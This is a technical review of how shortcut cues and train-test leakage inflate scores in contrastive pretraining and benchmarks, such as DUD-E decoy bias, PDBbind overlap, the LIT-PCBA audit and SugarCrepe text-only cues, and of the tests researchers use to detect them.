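Most drugs act by binding to a protein, often in a hollow on its surface called a pocket. In virtual screening, software ranks a library of molecules by how likely each is to bind a given pocket, and chemists then test only the top-ranked molecules in the laboratory.

Contrastive training suits this task because databases record many pairs that bind and few that do not. In *DrugCLIP*, Gao, Qiang and colleagues (2023) trained one encoder for pockets and one for molecules. Both encoders take the type and position of each atom as input. The training used CLIP's loss, so the negatives for a pocket are the molecules that bind the other pockets in the batch. A few of these may bind it too, but a typical protein binds far fewer than one molecule in a thousand. Once the molecule embeddings are stored, ranking them for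 a new pocket is fast. According to *Deep contrastive learning enables genome-wide virtual screening* (2026), DrugCLIP can be 10 million times faster than docking, which simulates how each molecule fits into the pocket.

A common score is the enrichment factor, binders' share of the top 1% of the ranking divided by their share of the whole library. A random ranking scores 1. After training on PDBbind, which also supplied ProtAlign's proteins, DrugCLIP scored 31.9 on the DUD-E benchmark and 5.5 on the LIT-PCBA benchmark. All three datasets have faults that can inflate such scores. In DUD-E, a model can often identify binders from the molecule alone. In PDBbind and LIT-PCBA, many test items resemble training items.

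### Recognising decoys without the protein

DUD-E covers 102 proteins and 22,886 molecules that bind them. For each binder, it adds about 50 decoys, which are presumed not to bind but are matched to the binder in physical properties such as weight. To reduce the risk that a decoy would bind, DUD-E ranked the candidates by structural similarity to the binder and discarded the most similar 75%.

Matching the decoys to the binders removed one cue, but discarding decoys that resembled the binders created another. Even a model with no information about the protein can easily tell the remaining decoys from the binders.

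Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, tested for this with a convolutional network that receives a 3D grid of the atoms in a protein pocket and the molecule docked there. For each protein, they trained the network on half of the binders plus 500 decoys, and tested it on the other half plus another 500 decoys. The average AUC, the probability that a random binder scores higher than a random decoy, was 0.98. They then replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and retrained the network. The average AUC was still 0.98, and the AUCs with and without the protein differed by an average of 0.001 per protein.

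This proves that the molecule is enough to solve the task, but not that a network given both inputs ignores the protein. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the networks trained on both inputs and removed the protein only during testing, which changed the AUC by 0.0006 on average. The task doesn't require a deep network either, since a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared only the molecules' chemical structures achieved an AUC above 0.90 on 97 of the 102 proteins.

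A network could recognize binders from the molecule alone for two reasons. The first is that molecules that bind the same protein often resemble one another, which Chen and colleagues call analogue bias. The second is decoy bias, which comes from how the decoys were selected. To separate the two, they also tested each molecule-only network on the other proteins, and they built a second test in which a protein's decoys were molecules known to bind one of the other 101 proteins. The table shows the average AUC.

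| Decoys in the test | Same protein as in training | Protein with a similar function | Protein with a different function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DUD-E decoys | 0.983 | 0.835 | 0.618 |
| Binders of other proteins | 0.927 | 0.682 | 0.500 |

The last column is the clearest evidence of decoy bias. A network that has learned only about the binders of one protein should score at chance on an unrelated protein, but it scored 0.618 with the original decoys. The score fell to chance when the decoys were binders of other proteins. The 0.927 in the first column comes mostly from analogue bias, which the new decoys do not remove. Resemblance to known binders helps to find more binders of the same protein, but it does not help with a protein that has no known binders.

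*Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes another correction, a network that generates decoys whose physical properties match the binder's more closely. But the average structural similarity between binders and decoys was 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 for the original DUD-E decoys, so better property matching may leave the structural cue in place.

### One-sided cues in contrastive training

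The networks in this study were classifiers, trained on binders and decoys from two different sources. DrugCLIP's loss doesn't give the same advantage to a cue in the molecule alone, because each molecule in a batch is the right answer for one pocket and a wrong answer for the others. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the encoders give the first molecule a probability of 0.9 for both pockets. The loss is 0.11 for the first pocket and 2.30 for the second. The average is 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 they would get by giving each molecule a probability of 0.5. The second test of Chen and colleagues works the same way, since its decoys are also other proteins' binders.

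Gao and colleagues compared DrugCLIP with a model that had the same type of encoder but learned to predict binding strength. They combined the embeddings of 20 molecules and 20 pockets into 400 pairs and plotted them. The binding-strength model's pairs clustered by molecule, which suggests that it gave a molecule similar scores for every pocket. DrugCLIP's pairs did not cluster, which is evidence against it using only one side of the pair, though a plot of 400 pairs is weak evidence of how it ranks a million decoys.

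A model can still score well on a benchmark through a one-sided preference that its training did not reward, for example if the molecule encoder happens to place decoys further from pockets in general. The molecule-only network of Chen and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.80 on 92 proteins after training on ten others. DrugCLIP, which had not trained on any DUD-E protein, had an AUC of 0.81. The similar scores do not show that DrugCLIP ignores the pocket, because the two models learned from different data, but an AUC of 0.81 does not prove that it uses the pocket either. One could test this by replacing every pocket embedding with the average of all of them and ranking the molecules again. Any enrichment that remained would come from the molecules alone.

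The risk is greater for the version of DrugCLIP that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on DUD-E. Its AUC was 0.97, but a classifier can score that high on DUD-E without using the protein as input.

Adding harder negatives can also bring a one-sided cue into contrastive training. *BindCLIP* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each pocket extra negatives that closely resemble the true molecule. These are never the right answer for that pocket, and they are sampled by a different rule than the positives, as were the off-grid sounds in AVE-Net's first negatives. Qiao and colleagues warn that the encoder may push all of these negatives into a remote region of the embedding space, where they no longer contribute to training. To counter this, *BindCLIP* adds a loss term that limits how far a hard negative can move from the molecule it resembles.

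Qiao and colleagues also found signs of a cue that pocket and molecule share. When they altered binders in ways that should disrupt binding, such as removing a group that forms a hydrogen bond, DrugCLIP's scores fell only slightly. The molecules it retrieved covered a narrower range of physical properties than the true binders. They conclude that coarse physical similarity may dominate the retrieval.

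### Near-duplicates in PDBbind

PDBbind contains about 19,000 protein structures, each with a bound molecule and a measured binding strength. Developers of models that predict this strength usually train on PDBbind and test on CASF, a benchmark of a few hundred structures from the same collection. Even after the CASF structures are removed from the training set, nearly identical ones remain in it.

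Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every training structure with every test structure on four measures:

- The TM score compares the shapes of the two proteins and runs from 0 to 1. It can reveal a shared pocket even when the sequences differ.
- The Tanimoto score compares the two molecules. It is roughly the number of small chemical fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either, so two molecules with 40 fragments each and 30 in common score 30/50, or 0.6.
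- The position measure superimposes the proteins and calculates the typical distance d between the atoms of the two molecules.
- The last measure is the difference in binding strength, on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten.

They removed a training structure if the TM score was above 0.8, the binding strengths were within one unit, and the Tanimoto score T satisfied

$$T + (1 - d) > 0.8$$

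with d in ångströms. For molecules with a Tanimoto score of 0.6, this means an average distance below 0.8 ångströms, while identical molecules can be up to 1.2 ångströms apart. They also removed any structure whose molecule was nearly identical to a test molecule (above 0.9) and bound about as strongly, whatever the protein.

Before this filtering, 49% of the CASF structures had a close match in the training data. Removing the matches meant dropping only 711 training structures, or 4%. Graber and colleagues then removed another 1,451 that were redundant within the training set and called the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

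They retrained two published models, Pafnucy and GenScore, and developed their own, called GEMS. They also tried a lookup that does no learning and averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training structures. The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF, in the same units as the binding strengths.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
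| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| Lookup, five most similar structures | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Lookup, five most similar molecules | 1.539 | 1.711 |

Pafnucy had the lowest error of any published model on the full benchmark when trained on PDBbind, but its typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30. GenScore's error rose much less, to 1.362.

The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the whole increase. On the 144 test structures that had no close match even before filtering, GEMS did better after training on CleanSplit (1.367) than on all of PDBbind (1.483). But Graber and colleagues had adapted GEMS's design to the filtered data, so this comparison favours CleanSplit somewhat.

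The filter may also make the test harder than it would be with truly new structures, because it removes a similar training structure only if its binding strength is also similar. The similar structures that remain differ from the test structure by more than one unit of binding strength, so they may mislead a model that relies on similarity. Graber and colleagues kept them because they show how a small chemical change can alter binding. Counting them and repeating the training without them would indicate how much they contribute to the larger errors.

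*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already split PDBbind by the similarity of both proteins and molecules, retrained four scoring methods, and assembled a new test set from structures published since 2020. Some developers now report results on several splits. *GRIPHIN*, for example, gives results on the original test set, CleanSplit and the Leak Proof version.

Graber and colleagues did not retrain any contrastive models, so their results do not show how much DrugCLIP's scores depend on overlap. Gao and colleagues excluded the benchmark's proteins from training, but related proteins that bind similar molecules could remain. In the DUD-E study, molecule-only networks trained on 28 other proteins, most of them kinases like TGFR1, could recognise TGFR1's binders with an AUC above 0.9.

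### The audit of LIT-PCBA

LIT-PCBA avoids DUD-E's decoy problem by using molecules that laboratories tested and found inactive. It covers 15 proteins, with a few query molecules known from crystal structures, and divides its data into training and validation sets using a method meant to reduce bias.

Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, nevertheless found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both the training and validation sets. They counted molecules as identical if they differed only in stereochemistry, the arrangement of their atoms in space. They also found more than 350 pairs of similar binders (Tanimoto score of at least 0.6) across the two sets, 323 of which involved a single protein, ALDH1.

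To show the effect, they ranked the validation molecules by their similarity to the closest training binder. This lookup had a median enrichment factor of 4.15 over the 15 proteins, the same as two neural encoders from CHEESE, a system that compares molecules in 3D. Its mean was 4.35, compared with 4.66 and 5.21 for the encoders.

The lookup is a useful baseline, but the tie in the medians is weak evidence. All three medians come from the same protein, MTORC1, where each method placed one of the 24 binders in the top 1%. The overlap counted in the audit also explains only part of the lookup's success. The shared inactive molecules cannot have helped, because the lookup uses only binders. The lookup also scored between 4.1 and 7.3 on four proteins for which the audit lists no similar pairs, probably because binders of the same protein are often similar to a lesser degree. The lookup came nearest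 to the highest possible score on ALDH1, where the close pairs are concentrated, as one would expect if those pairs helped.

Huang and colleagues name DrugCLIP among the models whose scores they consider inflated, but they did not retest it. They also acknowledge that overlap with LIT-PCBA's training set does not affect a model that trained on other data and had no access to those binders. DrugCLIP was trained this way for its LIT-PCBA score. Any inflation would depend on how closely the test molecules and proteins resemble DrugCLIP's own training data, which the audit did not measure.

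Huang and colleagues decided that LIT-PCBA was beyond repair and did not release a cleaned version, so there are no corrected scores to compare with the originals. LIT-PCBA's creators do not appear to have published a reply. Other benchmarks probably have similar problems. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* describes an audit of 51 datasets that found conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data. These flaws can change which algorithm appears best.

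### Why each leak needs its own test

A baseline that receives only the molecule or only the protein can completely miss overlap between the training and test sets. Suppose molecule A binds protein 1 but not protein 2, and molecule B binds protein 2 but not protein 1. If all four pairs appear in both sets, the baseline cannot do better than guessing, while a model that receives both inputs can memorise the four answers and score 100%.

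Conversely, a clean split can leave decoy bias in place. Chen and colleagues found 11 molecule-only networks that reached an AUC above 0.9 on the enzyme COMT, although each was trained on a protein that resembled COMT in neither sequence nor function. The one trained on HIV integrase reached 0.998. The training and test molecules were very different, with an average Tanimoto score below 0.13, so a similarity filter would have found nothing to remove. The networks still scored well because they had learned a pattern that the same selection rule had produced for both proteins.

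The two tests are more informative together when both leaks may be present. GEMS without the protein had an error of 1.424 after training on PDBbind. That score could reflect general rules, such as larger molecules binding more strongly, or memorised molecules. The error rose to 1.572 after training on CleanSplit, which suggests that memorisation contributed to the PDBbind score. Graber and colleagues take the poor result without the protein as a sign that GEMS depends on real interactions once the overlap is gone. But including the protein lowered the error by 0.20 on PDBbind and by 0.26 on CleanSplit, so the model's dependence on the protein increased only modestly.

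The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* relays the advice to test both a molecule-only and a protein-only model. Like feeding noise to a decoder of brain recordings, this takes little work and doesn't require deciding what counts as similar. A similarity-based split depends heavily on that decision, since its thresholds determine which items count as new.

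### Splits and tests in 2026

Recent contrastive models usually exclude the test proteins from at least part of their training data, but the filters vary. *CausalBind* (Li, Tian and Zhang, 2026) used three training databases. In two of them, it removed every experiment on a protein that appears in its test benchmarks, which reduced the number of experiments from 26,729 to 18,316. It did not filter the third, PDBbind, in this way, following two earlier contrastive models, LigUnity and HypSeek, so a test protein could still appear in training. The filter also matches proteins by database identifier, so it does not catch related proteins or similar molecules.

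On LIT-PCBA, the four versions of CausalBind had enrichment factors of 6.3 to 9.6, compared with 5.5 for DrugCLIP. The version with the highest enrichment factor on DUD-E (49.7) had the lowest of the four on LIT-PCBA. Some of this is noise, since repeated runs on LIT-PCBA varied by up to about one point, but the reversal fits the suspicion that part of a high DUD-E score is specific to DUD-E.

Li and colleagues also ran a stricter test on nine proteins from another benchmark, DEKOIS 2.0, that were absent from all three databases. A second version also separated the molecules by scaffold, or core structure. CausalBind outperformed LigUnity and HypSeek on both. These results are better evidence than the main ones that overlap doesn't explain CausalBind's advantage. But DEKOIS also relies on decoys, so the test still needs a molecule-only baseline to check for cues in the molecules alone.

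Navarro, Tholke and de Fabritiis (2026), in *Structure-guided molecular design with contrastive 3D protein-ligand learning*, trained on 1.3 million pairs and reported an enrichment factor of 5.63 on LIT-PCBA, slightly above DrugCLIP's. They call the test zero-shot because they did not fine-tune the model on the test proteins. This does not rule out that those proteins, or similar molecules, were in the training data. A different problem is that competing models are trained on different amounts of data. *h-MINT* (2026) addresses this by also comparing versions trained on PDBbind alone.

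The audit has had a mixed reception. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) warns about the overlap in LIT-PCBA, while *PLANET v2.0* (2026) uses the benchmark and cites its "unbiased processing and validation" as the reason.

Laboratory tests of new predictions don't depend on the decoys or the benchmark split. In one test, DrugCLIP had a 15% hit rate for the norepinephrine transporter, and researchers determined the structures of two of the inhibitors bound to the protein. A hit can still closely resemble a known binder in the training data, so measuring each hit's similarity to its nearest training molecule would help show whether the model had found something new.

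## How the leaks were found and corrected: a comparison

The table sets the main cases side by side. The last column gives the score with the leak, then the score after the correction.

| Cue | Route | Warning sign | Test | Correction | Scores before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein length | Data | Matching no better than length alone would give | Length-only baseline | Random pieces of the sequence | Length alone, 180 candidates: 75% → 1% (calculated). Family labels: 0.82 → 0.73 |
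| Text length | Data, sampling | Unrelated questions become similar when repeated | Repeating both texts | Positives of random length | Search: 0.126 → 0.182 |
| 0.04-second grid in sound | Sampling | Better matching but worse retrieval | Negatives from the same grid | The same | Matching: 87.6% → 81.9%. Retrieval: 1–2% better |
| Batch statistics | Architecture | Matching above 99.9% while classification falls | Shuffling as the only change | Shuffled keys | Classification: 52.5% → 54.4% |
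| Token position | Architecture, sampling | Low contrastive loss, poor language model | Negatives at the same position | The same, plus next-token prediction | Next-token loss: 7.33 → 2.93 |
| Number planted in picture and caption | Data | Perfect matching | Test pairs without numbers | Modified loss | CLIP, Flickr30k: 57.2% → 73.8% |
| Opening sentence of a caption | Data | Summary matches better than the full caption | Swapping sentences | Short caption without the summary | Urban1k: 82.7% → 92.6% |
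| Time of an EEG recording | Data | 92.9% accuracy from one millisecond | Arbitrary block labels | Random order of photographs | 100% → 2.7% |
| True previous words in EEG-to-text | Evaluation | Words supplied that a patient could not supply | Noise instead of EEG | Words withheld | BLEU-1: 39.3 → 13.7 |
| Selection of drug decoys | Sampling | Simple molecule comparison scores above 0.90 | Protein removed | Binders of other proteins as decoys | AUC, unrelated proteins: 0.618 → 0.500 |
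| Similar structures in training and test data | Overlap | Close matches for 49% of test items | Similarity search | Matches removed | Pafnucy's error: 1.046 → 1.484 |

No one has shown that a published protein model matches by length, so the first row describes a risk. Several of the other models were classifiers or text generators, but the same tests apply to contrastive models.

### Is the cue available?

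A cue-only baseline can be computed from the data alone. For protein length, this means counting the distinct lengths among the candidates. The result is the score a model could reach without using any content. It doesn't show that a particular model uses the cue, and it covers only cues that someone has thought of.

Training a small model on one input alone covers more. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, did this for benchmarks of questions about images or videos. They divided the test questions into five parts, trained a language model on only the text and answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had a score.

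On the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the average probability the model gave the correct option rose from 25.5% to 39.1% after this training. On MMStar, whose makers had tried to keep only questions that need the image, it rose from 24.2% to 29.5%. Without the training, the two benchmarks would have looked equally clean. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", a pattern that a model can learn from the other questions. A similar check for contrastive data could be to train small encoders on only the lengths, file sizes and recording times of some validation pairs and test them on the rest.

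Researchers can detect a cue that is hard to measure directly by training a network on a task that should be impossible without it. Iashin and colleagues trained a network to predict a clip's starting point and found compression traces in MPEG-4 Part 2 video. The network's errors helped to identify the source. When the correct starting point was frame 15, the network also tended to favour frames 3 and 27, each 12 frames away, which is the spacing of key frames in that format. A network that relied on the content of the scene would more likely have confused neighbouring frames.

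Like a baseline, this test only shows that a cue is available, and a score at chance doesn't rule one out.

### Does the model use it?

Testing with matched negatives changes only the candidates, not the trained model. If the model's accuracy falls sharply when all candidates have the same length, it probably relied on length. The matched and unmatched tests need the same number of candidates. Matched candidates may also resemble the true partner in other ways. Proteins of equal length, for instance, are more often related, which makes them harder to tell apart by their content. This is less of a problem for sounds on and off the 0.04-second grid, which differ in almost nothing else.

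Another option is to remove the cue from the test data. However, the model was never trained on inputs without the cue, so it may fail simply because they are unfamiliar. A control model trained with the cue on only one side of each pair, like those of Bleeker and colleagues, can settle whether unfamiliarity caused the failure.

A misleading cue can give even clearer evidence. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the number that belongs to a caption about a bus. Encoders that rely on the number will choose the bus caption, and their accuracy across many such pairs will fall below chance, as it did for a text classifier that scored 0% on reviews of misleading length. An unfamiliar or difficult test normally lowers accuracy towards chance, not far below it.

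Replacing one input of each pair with noise tests whether the model can match pairs using information other than that input's content. If the noise is independent of the N candidates, no encoder can find the right partner more than 1 time in N on average, unless something else still links the pair, such as the length of the noise or the batch it was in. A higher score therefore proves a leak, but a score at chance rules out only the cues that the noise preserved. Running the test once with noise of the original length and once with noise of a fixed length isolates the effect of length.

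Leaving out an input altogether can also reveal a leak, and it is worth doing this for each input in turn. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that test whether a model recognises questions the image cannot answer. On one, a classifier that received only the question text identified the unanswerable questions perfectly. On another, a classifier that received only the image did the same, because the benchmark's makers had left visible traces when they masked parts of the pictures.

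Tests that remove an input need their own chance baseline. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar's 1,500 questions with and without the images. The models' average accuracy was the same both times on 20.2% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the no-image results among the questions, 17.0% still had equal accuracy, so only 3.2 percentage points were more than coincidence. Even that excess doesn't prove that the text alone was enough to answer the questions, because all three models were wrong with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions with equal accuracy.

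Refusals can also make the test misleading. Without images, one of the three models gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, so a low score may mean that the model declined to guess, not that the text contained no cue.

Repeating a test helps to distinguish answers based on a cue from lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% when it received no pictures or video. Without them, it solved 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time. A reliable text cue would have produced more consistent success.

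### Does the shortcut matter downstream?

A high matching score doesn't show whether an encoder represents the content well or exploits a cue. Both kinds of encoder can score close to 100%, and held-out pairs usually contain the same cue as the training pairs. AVE-Net and MoCo both matched pairs well while leaks made their embeddings worse.

Comparing matching accuracy with downstream results is especially useful because it can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. But a gap between the two can have other causes. Arandjelović and Zisserman compared AVE-Net with the earlier L³-Net after removing the grid cue from both. The two networks had almost equal matching accuracy, at 81.9% and 80.8%. When searching for sounds with an image, however, AVE-Net scored 0.561 and L³-Net scored 0.418, barely above the 0.407 of random results.

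L³-Net's architecture caused the low score. The network joins its image and sound features and uses further layers to predict whether they match, so nothing forces the two kinds of feature into a common space. Aligning them afterwards with a standard statistical method raised the score to 0.531, so L³-Net had evidently learned useful content, but in a form that did not suit the search.

The downstream test can also contain the cue, as the standard benchmarks for long captions did.

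### Why scores can fall after a correction

A lower score after a correction may mean that the cue is gone, but the correction may also have removed useful information or made the test harder. For example, after training on random pieces of sequences, the protein model of Yanai and colleagues produced sequence embeddings that predicted family labels less well, perhaps only because the test used whole sequences.

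That explanation can't account for the whole effect, because the structure encoder's accuracy also fell, from 0.82 to 0.75, even though it received whole structures in both training and testing. The pieces evidently provided a poorer training signal because they had less content, were shorter, or both.

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) reports a similar drop. It tests two ways of using a protein language model to predict which residues touch. Both scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on proteins chosen to avoid overlap with the model's training data. These proteins were also harder, so the paper reports the drop as an upper limit on the effect of leakage.

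In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved that removing a feature irrelevant to the task can reduce the accuracy of linear models with more parameters than training examples. This can happen even if the feature occurs equally often with every label, and the model may come to rely more on other irrelevant features. They found similar effects in nonlinear models that classify comments and photographs of faces.

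One control for a correction that removes material is to remove the same amount at random. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to delete 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, mostly ones that a model could answer from patterns in the text. The score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, so the advantage of having the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4, which shows that the growth came from the choice of questions. When they pruned MMMU, a benchmark of questions that demand specialist knowledge, the advantage grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random deletion produced.

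### What each correction costs

**Removing the cue** is straightforward when the cue is meaningless, as with a serial number. Natural cues are harder to separate from the content. Leaving out all pictures that contain text also discards pictures of shop signs and book covers, and shrinks the training set. Removal may also be incomplete, as when side-chain atoms left in a protein file still reveal the amino acids.

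**Giving the cue equally to positives and negatives** does almost no harm if the sampling code created the difference. But if the cue is a real property, such as protein length, training no longer rewards the encoders for representing it. This correction also requires knowing what the cue is. After Moon and colleagues matched their language model's candidates by position, the model apparently switched to recognising the document.

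**Randomising the cue** removes the need to search for matching candidates. Examples include taking random pieces of proteins, repeating sentences at random and shifting a soundtrack by a random amount. The change has to be unpredictable, and each method can destroy useful information, such as the exact timing of a soundtrack.

**Changing the architecture** leaves the data untouched, but it helps only if information leaks through the network, and the replacement may have its own weaknesses. In MoCo, group normalisation closed the leak, but the model classified images less accurately than the leaking version.

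**Changing the loss** doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, but it has the weakest results. Neither of the two modified losses undid more than about half of the damage from planted numbers. Such losses also need tuning, and each setting requires another training run. Bleeker and colleagues tried five strengths of one method and seven limits for the other.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team trains encoders to match protein sequences to structures and reports 97% validation accuracy (all figures here are invented). The team tests its 9,000 validation proteins, 30 for each of 300 lengths, in random groups of 180.

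The team considers length, amino-acid names, batch statistics and near-copies of training proteins as possible sources of the leak. The code shows that the structure encoder receives only backbone atoms, which rules out amino-acid names, and that neither encoder uses batch normalisation, which rules out batch statistics. A similarity search finds no near-copies, so length is the only candidate left.

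A group of 180 contains about 136 different lengths on average, so length alone would give an accuracy of about 76%. The model scores well above this, but it could still be relying on shortcuts. Suppose the encoders also registered one crude property with ten equally common values, such as the share of the protein that forms helices. If this property were independent of length, the two together would give an accuracy of 97%.

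**Rerunning with matched negatives.** The team now tests each sequence against all 30 structures of its length. For comparison, it also tests each sequence against its own structure and 29 random ones. Encoders that used only length and the crude property would score 99.5% with the random candidates and 32% with the matched ones.

The team trains a second model on random crops of the sequences, leaving the structures whole. It repeats both kinds of training several times to see how much the results vary by chance, and measures how well the sequence embeddings predict the protein's fold. The fold results are more informative than matching accuracy, which will probably fall whatever the first model had learned, because a crop identifies a protein less well than the whole sequence does.

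| Possible outcome | Random candidates | Same-length candidates | Fold accuracy, whole sequences | Fold accuracy, random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length hardly used | 99% | 96% | 80% | 77% |
| Length crowded out the content | 99% | 32% | 55% | 70% |
| Length and content both used | 99% | 65% | 80% | 74% |

If the first model is 96% accurate among candidates of the same length, it can tell proteins apart without using length. The team should keep it, since cropping only made fold prediction worse. This result would rule out dependence on length, but the model could still depend on another cue that the team overlooked.

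The 32% result among same-length candidates and the better fold prediction after cropping are strong evidence of a harmful shortcut. The team should use the second model, or train a third with some same-length negatives and see whether it does even better.

The result of 65% is harder to interpret. The first model relied partly on length, but cropping lowered fold accuracy from 80% to 74%. A further run could train the model on cropped pieces with the protein's original length attached as a number. If fold accuracy returned to 80%, length itself was probably useful for predicting folds. If it stayed at 74%, the missing parts of the sequence would be the more likely cause of the drop, and same-length negatives would be a better correction than cropping.

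### Leakage across scientific fields

Leakage also affects research outside contrastive pretraining. In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers with errors in 17 scientific fields that use machine learning. Their list, last updated in May 2024, covers 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected four studies that had reported that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older method. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the studies.

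The total of 648 does not show how common leakage is, because 21 of the 41 reviews have no figure for the number of papers examined. The other 20 examined 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. The share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in Li and colleagues' review of EEG studies to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 560 affected papers, and without it the share is 48%.

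Even these shares are not estimates for science as a whole, because researchers may choose to review fields where they already suspect a problem, and the reviews look for different errors. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total is probably a "vast underestimate". They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because those fields check their published work more carefully.

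The list is even less informative about shortcuts in pretraining. It covers studies that use machine learning to reach scientific conclusions and deliberately excludes research on machine learning methods, which is where many contrastive models are developed. Many of its entries concern a missing or faulty split between training and test data. Only seven of the 41 reviews mention features that the model should not have had, the category closest to a shared cue.

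### Image-text benchmarks that need no image

Benchmarks for image-text models offer more direct evidence. Several test whether a model can tell a correct caption, such as "a girl in white facing a man in black", from a false one with the colours swapped. Older benchmarks used rules to generate the false captions, and these rules produced implausible phrases such as "olives and grapes inside a plate".

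In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, on such captions. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat all 17 CLIP models they tried on nine of ten tasks. They then built a new benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, with false captions written by ChatGPT and checked by people.

The final step balanced the scores of the two text-only models. If the true caption was more plausible by a certain amount in 300 examples, and the false caption was more plausible by the same amount in 100, this step kept 100 of each. The rule covered plausibility and grammar together. Both text-only models then scored about 50%, which is chance.

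Results on the new benchmark, SugarCrepe, also made one training method look less effective. Some researchers had added rule-generated false captions to CLIP's training batches as hard negatives. When these captions contained an inserted "no" or "not", accuracy on false captions of that type rose from 61.2% to 99.5%, but accuracy on SugarCrepe changed by less than one point. The encoders had apparently learned to reject captions containing the negation words.

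SugarCrepe's correction, which balanced the scores of two text-only models, left cues that other models could still use. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained captioning models and tested them on SugarCrepe without the images. The best reached 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model with the images.

One of these cues was length. In some examples, the false caption is the true one with an object or attribute added. A language model that chose the caption with the higher total probability was right in 92% to 94% of these cases. Each additional word lowers the total, so this method favours the shorter caption. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the score by the number of tokens, accuracy fell to 51.6% for added attributes and 16.3% for added objects.

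They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and testing several images and captions together. Favoring one caption regardless of the image then no longer helps a model, just as favoring one molecule regardless of the protein doesn't help when the decoys are other proteins' binders.

A text-only score doesn't prove that a model with access to the image ignores it. CLIP scored well below the best text-only model on SugarCrepe, so it was not fully exploiting the text cues. Text-only success also doesn't always come from a flaw in the benchmark's construction. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five recent models answered 51.2% of MMMU's questions without the images. But when Brown and colleagues trained a language model on most of MMMU's text and answers, the probability it gave to correct answers on the remaining questions hardly changed (34.2% before, 33.6% after). The questions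 seem to be answerable mainly from general knowledge, and rebalancing the answers would not change that.

These audits can't show how common such cues are, because their authors chose well-known or suspect benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks also share photographs, especially from MS-COCO, so the results are not independent. Estimating how common shortcuts are in contrastive pretraining would require a random sample of published models, with a cue-only baseline and a matched-negative test for each. No such survey appears to exist.
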